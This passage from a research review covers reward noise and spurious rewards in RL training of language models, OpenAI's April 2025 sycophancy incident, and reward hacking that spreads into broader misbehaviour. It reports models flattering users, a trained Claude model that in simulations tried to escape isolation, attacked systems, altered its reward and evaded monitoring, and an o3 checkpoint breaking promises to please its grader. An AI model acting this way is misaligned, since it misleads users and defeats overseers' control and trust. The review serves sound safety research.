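| The same, using only problems where that answer was marked wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. If the effects are additive, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on whether the rewarded answers were right.

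The result did not hold for other model families. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The result also weakened on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME competition, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear lead, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

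The model improved with random rewards, whether each answer had a 0.1%, 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a reward. It stayed the same only when the chance was zero, which makes all rewards equal. The improvement is unexpected because random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero.

### Clipping and habits the model already had

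Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how far one batch can push a probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in either direction.

If a token starts with a probability of 50%, random rewards push it up and down equally often while it stays between 40% and 60%. Above 60%, clipping cancels the upward pushes but not the downward ones, so the probability drifts back down. Below 40%, the opposite happens. A token that starts at 85% would have to pass 102% to reach its upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never cancels its upward pushes but still cancels the downward ones below 68%. Over many batches, the policy becomes more certain of whatever it already tended to write.

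This can raise a score only if the model has a habit that helps. Shao and colleagues found one they call *code reasoning*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code were right 28.0% of the time. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, or roughly half the observed gain.

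They checked the explanation in several ways:

- Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points with no training at all. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.
- When answers containing Python could no longer earn a reward, the reward for a boxed answer stopped helping. The reward for wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code cannot be the only useful habit.
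- Without clipping, random rewards did not reproduce the steady rise in 650 steps. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the seed, so a single run without clipping could have supported either conclusion.

The same process can fail in other models. A version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers. Only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code, so strengthening its habit of writing code could not help.

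### Questions the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues propose another explanation, *benchmark contamination*, which means that test questions, often with their solutions, were in the text a model learned from. To test for this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word and answer the question. For comparison, they used LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model.

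| Model and task | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: completes the problem exactly | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: gives the right answer | 53.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: completes the problem exactly | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: gives the right answer | 2.4% | 1.0% |

A model can't reliably solve a problem when two fifths of the question is missing, so the first column is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. It doesn't yet show that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards.

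To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

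Besides being new to the model, the long sums with decimal answers in this test are a different task from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also note that the model was less sure of its tokens on the 10-step sums, often around 50%, where clipping does not push probabilities up. The failure of random rewards on new arithmetic is therefore consistent with contamination, but also with a useful habit that does not apply to sums.

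The two accounts can both be true. Clipping explains how a random reward strengthens existing tendencies, and a memorised answer is one such tendency.

#### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting model. Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues put the questions into the official chat format, which those models had not learned to use. With plain questions, the starting score was close to the trained model's later score. Training with any reward could therefore raise the score by teaching the model to use the format.

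Shao's team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a meaningless prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting that needs no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples. That seems a fair minimum, and a 20-point gain over a badly prompted model is not enough to meet it.

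### Later studies of both explanations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report that random rewards also improved models from the Llama and QwQ families, which would be hard to explain by contamination in one model. They also argue that clipping adds too little to the update for the model to learn from it. They say clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which does not necessarily improve it.

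Their mathematical argument gives an upper limit on the size of the clipping effect. That limit is inversely proportional to the smallest probability the policy gives any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most 1 in 100,000, so the limit can be very loose. The case against clipping therefore depends mainly on their experiments, which focused on MATH-500, the benchmark whose reliability is in question.

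Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a Qwen model trained on such rewards. During training, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues then copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time. In Qwen, this restored much of the accuracy gain for layers up to 20, but much less from layer 21 on. In Llama, it restored very little at any layer. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers raised or lowered the performance that Yan and colleagues attribute to memory.

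The weak point is how they chose the questions. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that memory caused the change. But on LiveMathBench they found a small gain that memory can't easily explain, and the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. They suggest that the model had learned to format its solutions better.

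*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) is evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. Training with random rewards raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out questions, even though strings of random tokens replaced the training questions. The gain depended on keeping an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A random string has no solution to recall, so training must have strengthened a general way of responding to the instruction. Another OLMo-2 checkpoint changed less when trained on the same answers and rewards, which may help explain why earlier studies of this model family found little effect.

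Researchers have not settled how much of the original 21.4 points came from memory, from code reasoning and from learning the format, or whether clipping is necessary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, also calls the question open, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping rules. Researchers could separate the causes by training two copies of a model, only one of which had seen the test questions, each with and without clipping.

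A 20-point gain by a Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH-500 is not evidence that the model learned mathematics from its reward. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Wrong labels and a misleading training reward

Some of the answers that Shao and colleagues rewarded as wrong in their experiment were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the labels marked incorrect and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker did not match equivalent answers written in different forms. Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set with language models and by hand and removed 16.4% of it, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

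They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels and compared it with the same model trained on clean data. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts per problem, it was less likely than the untrained model to get at least one correct answer.

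Yet the model trained on wrong labels had an average training reward 149% higher than the model trained on clean data, or about 2.5 times as high. The entropy of its policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, was 9% lower on average.

In the clean run, the reward was the share of answers that were correct. In the other run, it was the share that matched the wrong label. Each wrong label was the answer the starting model most often gave to that problem, so the model could earn a high reward by repeating its usual mistakes, and each reward made those mistakes more likely. Models that score their own answers by majority vote can reinforce their mistakes in the same way, but here the labels stayed fixed.

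A developer comparing the two training curves would have picked the worse model. A rising training reward shows only that the policy agrees more often with its labels or checker, which is easy when the policy makes the same mistakes they do. Scoring both models throughout training on a small set of independently checked questions would have revealed the difference.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 tasks (62%) taken from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, needed correction. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably close the gap.

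### Why some training survives a great deal of noise

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Lv and co-workers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by distinguishing *random errors*, which do not depend on what the answer says once we know whether it is correct, from *systematic errors*, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Let a be the chance that the checker rewards a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, the difference between the average reward for a right answer and for a wrong one is

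J = 1 − a − b

J is 1 when the checker makes no errors. If it reverses 40% of its verdicts, J is 0.2, so correct answers still earn more on average, but training favours them only a fifth as strongly. At 50%, J is 0 and the rewards give the policy no information about which answers are correct. Above 50%, J is negative and training favours wrong answers.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, noise weakens the learning signal more on hard prompts. If a model solves a prompt half the time, reversing 40% of the rewards cuts the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers from 2 to 0.4. If it solves the prompt one time in ten, the gap falls from 3.3 to 0.4.

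Wrong labels in an answer key differ from random errors because they favour the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the correct answer is 36 and a model often outputs 42. A checker that reverses 20% of its verdicts at random rewards 36 in 80% of cases and 42 in 20%, so training still favours 36. If the answer key lists 42, the checker always rewards 42 and never rewards 36.

The most damaging errors are those the policy can trigger on any question. These results, all from studies in the review, show the range:

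| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Wrong answers in the answer key | 1.5 points lost with 10% wrong, 9.8 points with all wrong |
| Programming tests that let some bad programs through | Training reward rose by 8.4 points; held-out accuracy hardly changed |
| Any answer containing "python" earns the reward | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% without the error |

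In the last case, the policy could write one word and stop doing the arithmetic. According to Egashira and co-workers, who reported that result, the damage depends on how much extra reward a trigger brings and how often the model already produces it. If a model solves 60% of problems, a trigger word that guarantees the reward raises its average reward by up to 0.4 points per answer. If the word works only half the time, a policy that relies on it alone averages 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would earn by solving the problems. In their experiment, the policy did not learn to exploit such a trigger.

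Language models that act as judges have real flaws of this kind. One judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow. A policy trained against it produced just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another experiment, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, so a developer who ran only one seed would have had an even chance of missing the flaw.

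A checker that wrongly rejects good answers can also change a policy's behaviour. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. Its accuracy did not drop, but no user had asked for Chinese.

Even random noise harms performance. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In experiments with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty but no clipping, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. With a KL penalty, more training may not recover the lost points, because noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty. The review compares studies with different models and training budgets, so it supports the ranking of these kinds of error better than any particular number.

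### Prompts labelled "too hard"

Developers also use rewards to choose training data. Some methods skip prompts that the model almost never solves, or treat them differently, because the model learns little from them with GRPO. An earlier study called some of these prompts unlearnable because the model barely improved on them, even though it occasionally solved them.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested whether prompts keep that label when measured again. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 maths problems, and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 8 attempts, a problem counts as hard only if the model never solves it, so chance alone can mislabel it. A problem with a true success rate of 20% fails all 8 attempts and counts as hard 17% of the time (0.8⁸), while one with a true rate of 5% gets at least one success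 and doesn't count as hard 34% of the time.

They measured agreement between two lists of hard prompts as the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They estimated an agreement of 0.63 with 8 attempts per prompt and 0.73 with 16. At 0.63, two lists of 100 prompts would share about 77. With 128 attempts per prompt, two evaluations of the same model had an agreement of 0.88. Reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 attempts per prompt, although that number depends on how many prompts lie near the threshold.

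The rule for combining results mattered even more. After five training runs, the earlier study's rule kept 74 of the same 292 candidates as unlearnable, while a different rule kept 228. The earlier study's rule also discarded prompts that had earned no reward in at least one run. Chakma and colleagues gave the model 128 more attempts at each of 218 of these discarded prompts, and it solved 116 of the prompts at least once.

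The earlier study did find a real difference between prompts. The supposedly unlearnable ones improved at a little over a third of the rate of the learnable ones, so "slow to learn" describes them better. Unstable labels also didn't clearly harm training. Two selection rules that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal produced models less than one point apart, though the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good. A label based on 8 attempts may be good enough for arranging training data, but it is poor evidence that a model can't learn a particular problem.

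### What carries over to human feedback

Human annotators make random errors when they click the wrong button or judge in a hurry, and systematic errors when they consistently prefer longer or more confident answers. A reward model learns from both, so the distinction between random and systematically wrong rewards also applies to human feedback.

Suppose annotators would choose one answer over another 82% of the time, a score difference of 1.5 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a third of their choices are then reversed at random, the better answer wins only 61% of comparisons, and a reward model with plenty of data would learn a difference of 0.43. It would still rank the answers correctly, but the smaller difference weakens the training signal for the policy and makes a fixed KL penalty relatively stronger. This fits the simulated experiments by Aouad and colleagues, where more comparisons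 kept helping even with a third of the labels reversed.

A preference for length is closer to the "python" trigger, since a policy can make almost any answer longer. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the assistants that turned half their answers into lists had learned to use a similar trigger. Gupta and Joshi also mention a study of reinforcement learning from preferences in which a method designed to withstand noise did significantly worse, in some settings, when the errors were tied to particular features of the behaviour.

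Experiments in which judges score open-ended answers resemble RLHF more closely than maths experiments do. When a policy trained against a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. Other researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, and policies learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 steps. The policies did not exploit the other two, so even a systematic error does no such harm if the policy never finds it.

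The tolerance to random noise carries over less well to learned reward models. A checker that makes random errors makes them independently for each answer, so they average out over training. But an annotator's random mistake can become a systematic error in the reward, because the frozen reward model trained on it repeats its effect whenever the policy gives a similar answer. Other comparisons outweigh the mistake for common kinds of answer, but not always for rare ones, as with the worthless answer that won its only comparison by luck.

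The gains from random rewards may not carry over to assistants either, because these experiments tested mathematics, where a model may have memorised the answer, and most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer to recall. RLHF could still strengthen existing habits, such as a familiar format, regardless of the reward model's scores. To check this, developers could train one copy of the assistant on random scores and another on the real reward model, then ask people to compare their answers.

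## Large language models in development and use: which trained behaviour carries over

Developers train commercial language models on many rewards at once, and millions of people then use them in situations that no test covers. Evidence from these models shows whether the faults seen in small experiments matter at full scale, but it has weaknesses. Developers usually train a large model only once, so nobody knows what another random seed would have produced. They seldom publish a control run that leaves out the suspected cause, and most accounts of a failure come from the company responsible for it.

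### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

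OpenAI explained the failure twice. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the fuller account, the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had said in its first post that it already used such ratings to shape its models, so the new part of this change seems to have been the extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

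A modest change in reward weights can be enough to make flattering answers more common instead of less. Suppose that in each round of training the main reward alone would lower the share of flattering answers by 1 percentage point, and user ratings alone would raise it by 2. With weights of 80% for the main reward and 20% for the ratings, the share falls by 0.4 points per round (−0.8 + 0.4). With weights of 60% and 40%, it rises by 0.2 points (−0.6 + 0.8), although the main reward still has the larger weight.

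Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model then went through further checks before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |

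The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI usually measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in such tests, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If people give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, it scores well in both training and the test, which hides the over-optimisation.

The expert testers did not depend on those ratings. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over the testers' vague unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

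Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which matters because a rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect whether the advice turned out badly a month later.

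OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company arrived at it after the fact. It called the explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI could test this by training models with and without the new reward, using several seeds for each. It reports no such experiment in either post, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the shift is unknown.

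### When cheating in training spreads

In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader instead of doing the work. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks might become unreliable only at programming, or it might also start to behave badly in other ways.

The worry goes back to a 2025 experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in which Owain Evans and co-workers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, proposed theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because the broader misbehaviour appears without being trained. It did not appear when the training requests were for insecure code to use in a computer security class, so the reason for writing the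 code mattered as well as the code itself.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also lead to broader misbehaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, groups that work with other studies in which a narrow fault spread to harmful advice, deception or sabotage of safety research.

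A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), borrows one feature of the Anthropic design by including hints about the available exploits in the model's instructions. It uses 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct program can fail while a cheating one passes. As a control, the researchers trained other models on a version of the same environment with the loopholes closed. Without this control, they could not tell whether a change in behaviour came from cheating or just from extra reinforcement learning on code. They also tried to prevent the spread by first training models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not work.

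#### A model trained on flawed tasks

Flawed tasks also turn up in real training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese trade report on an account Anthropic published in August 2026, says the company saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February and discarded three days of training. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month to review them. More than 10% of the environments had problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings.

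Qi and co-workers at Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat, to learn how such environments affect a model. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its isolated computer, attacked internal and outside systems, altered its own reward function and tried to evade safety monitoring. According to ITmedia, neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did anything comparable.

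The comparison with the earlier copy shows that the added training changed the model, but it does not separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training in general. *Shallow Beliefs* separates the two by closing the loopholes. The released models' good behaviour is slight evidence that more training alone was not the cause, since they had also gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, though with a different mixture of tasks.

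Astral Codex Ten reports that the model behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude Opus when a test did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape to the open internet when someone encouraged it to. But it could comply with such requests when researchers told it that a grader would score the result and made the grader clearly visible. The harmful request was the same in both cases, so the expectation of a grade must have made the difference.

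A fault confined to graded tasks could still appear in much of the work companies use agents for. Programming agents often have automatic tests to pass, a target to reach or a reviewer's checklist to meet, and any of these could look like a grader.

Anthropic investigated the flawed environments after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its experiment makes reward hacking a plausible cause of such behaviour, but Anthropic does not claim it was the only one. The test environments were also faulty. The models were told they had no internet access when they did, and in some cases a real website had the same name as the fictional target.

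Finding such incidents is difficult even with complete records. Anthropic first searched its transcripts with an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that had internet access. A later check of that set found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These records include situations nobody designed as a test, but reviewers still have to know what signs to look for.

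### Good behaviour spreads too

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour learned in training would spread in the same way. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and had its own marking criteria. In one conversation, an operations manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visiting VIP. A good answer proposes a workaround, or updates only a few idle robots with a way to undo the change.

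They trained one model with 95% ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5% of these conversations. A baseline model received only the ordinary data, with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 for the baseline to 0.607. The more demanding comparison used 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, covering deception, reward hacking, health advice and more:

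| Result on 53 independent evaluations | Number |
|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | 44 |
| Significantly better | 30 |
| Significantly worse | 3 |

The average gain was 9.1 percentage points, and the significance tests account for the number of comparisons. If each result were an independent coin toss, 44 or more wins out of 53 would almost never happen. But the evaluations overlap in subject, so they provide less evidence than 53 independent trials would.

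Jagadeesh and colleagues ran two variants to check whether the gains came simply from training on similar subjects. In one, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code and of deceptive reasoning. In the other, they removed all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations. Because the model improved in both variants despite the different data, it is also less likely that one lucky run explains the result.

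One possible explanation is that training strengthens a general disposition that affects many kinds of answer. To look for one, the researchers compared the scores of many OpenAI models on a wide range of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, and a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance. The evaluations do seem to have a factor in common, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A developer can't infer from a model's good score on honesty that it will also do well on other evaluations, such as those for reward hacking.

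The trained model also held up better when prompts pushed it towards harmful behaviour. When the researchers later trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, performance on alignment tests fell less for the model trained on the good-trait data. They say more work is needed to find out why.

### Why the spread was wide in some studies and narrow in others

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

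| Study | What training reinforced | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and co-workers | Insecure code, with no innocent reason for it | Advice, opinions and other ordinary conversation |
| MacDiarmid and co-workers | Reward hacking, with hints about exploits | Broader misbehaviour |
| Qi and co-workers | Success on 80 flawed tasks | Mainly other tasks with a visible grader |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Fifteen good traits in twelve fields | Most of 53 evaluations, including other fields |

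One explanation is that the effect of training a behaviour depends on what it suggests about the person who would do it. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code without being asked is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who does it for a class is not. Astral Codex Ten proposes that a model may similarly see cheating on a training task as something done for an acceptable reason, and so not act maliciously elsewhere. This fits the security-class result, but it fits *Shallow Beliefs* less well, because tens of thousands of documents offering an innocent interpretation of reward hacking did not stop the spread there.

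The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist offers another explanation, which distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A catchy writing style is a reflex that a model shows everywhere, even when users ask it to stop. A long plan to break into a system makes sense only if it serves the model's goal, so a model that learned such plans in graded tasks has no use for them in an ordinary conversation. Nostalgebraist bases this explanation on everyday use of two models, not on a controlled experiment. John Schulman instead distinguishes between kinds of grader. A model can trick an automatic checker outright, but it can only flatter or mislead a grader that follows written criteria. He suggests that models treat people more like the second kind of grader.

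A simpler possible explanation is that all 80 of Qi's training environments had a grader, so "cheat when there is a grader" and "cheat everywhere" would have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on policies close to the starting model, and the narrower rule stays closer because it doesn't change how the model behaves in ordinary conversations. In the study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the good behaviour appeared in realistic conversations, which are much more like ordinary use than a programming benchmark is.

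That can't be the whole explanation, because MacDiarmid and co-workers also started from reward hacking and reported that misbehaviour spread broadly. The studies used different models, tasks and tests for misbehaviour. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one starting model on the same flawed tasks, changing one feature at a time, such as how visible the grader is or the stated reason for cheating.

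Repeated runs matter here as well. The design of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes three runs of reward-hacking training for each model. Each run has 50 steps of 40 tasks, with 8 attempts per task, or 16,000 attempts. Some runs also include questions whose answers are graded against a *constitution*, a written statement of how the model should behave. Control runs instead include the same number of ordinary chat requests, graded for helpfulness, to check that any benefit comes from the constitution rather than from extra training. There is only one control run per model, so a small difference from it could be due to chance.

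### Policies aimed at the grader

Qi's model behaved as though it was pursuing whatever the grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) presents a way to measure this behaviour, which it calls *reward-seeking*. It defines the term as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers cause its behaviour. A model can be a reward hacker without being a reward-seeker, for instance if it skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader.

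A model's written reasoning sometimes makes reward-seeking obvious. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. A checkpoint from late in training reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on its beliefs without writing them down, so its written reasoning is not a reliable measure of reward-seeking.

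Højmark and colleagues instead change the beliefs. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook pages that present opposite facts. For example, the documents for the first copy say that graders reward one style of code and the developer prefers another. The documents for the second copy reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its documents say the grader rewards, and rate₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its documents say the developer prefers. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model follows the developer, the gap is negative. If the documents merely made one style more familiar, both copies would use it more often and the effect would cancel, because both sets of documents mention both styles.

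They applied this to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, before any safety training. The grader gap generally rose during training. The gap stayed close to zero in documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as the user and the developer, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The most revealing test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The paper on the same experiments, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

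| What the documents say the grader rewards | Earlier checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A tester who ran only the condition where the grader rewards honesty would have chosen the late checkpoint, which kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the earlier one. In the other condition, the late checkpoint kept its promise only 13% of the time. Its honesty in the first condition depended on the model's prediction of what would score well.

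Held-out environments don't distinguish a policy aimed at the task from one aimed at the grader. Testers can change the subject, the wording and the tools, but every test needs some way to score the answer, and a capable model may predict what will score well. The two policies give the same answers as long as each test's grader rewards the intended behaviour. Reward and intended behaviour then always occur together, like the coin and the far right of every CoinRun level. New seeds and new reward models don't separate the policies either, since a policy aimed at the grader will aim at the new one. Punishing bad behaviour in training may only teach the model more about what the grader rewards.

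A reward-seeker can still fail a graded test if it misjudges what the test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards following all instructions. A visible grader similarly made the model trained by Qi and co-workers behave worse. Graded tests therefore expose a reward-seeker that thinks results are rewarded however they are achieved, but not one that thinks good conduct is rewarded. Adding safety tests to training could turn the first kind into the second without changing its aim.

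This also limits what the 53 evaluations by Jagadeesh and colleagues can establish. They show that good behaviour spread to new graded tests. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at recognising what an alignment test rewards. Training copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about its grader would help distinguish the two.

Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, each to please a different authority (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, each model's gaps were in favour of the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in another reward-hacking model,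 which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less strongly.

The upward trend comes from only one training run, however, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. These models could behave very differently once the grader no longer has any influence over them.

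### Measuring which traits training selects

These studies mostly compare a model before and after training, and they don't show which part of the training made a trait more common. Redwood Research offers a verbal explanation, the behavioural selection model. In this model, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced, but the result also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with.

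Trait Selection Decomposition aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Van der Weij, Schindler and co-workers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced the framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Its central quantities are a trait's rate, or how common the behaviour is, and the training pressures that raise or lower that rate. The researchers report verifying the framework across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

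A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology to calculate how a trait changes. For one update of the policy, it gives

new trait level − old trait level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's trait score, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The weight ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, the average of ω · s minus the product of the averages of ω and s, with all averages weighted by the probabilities before the update. The full Price equation has a second term for changes in an answer's trait score, which is zero when the scores are fixed.

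Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and an update rewards only correctness, multiplying the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8:

| Answer | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

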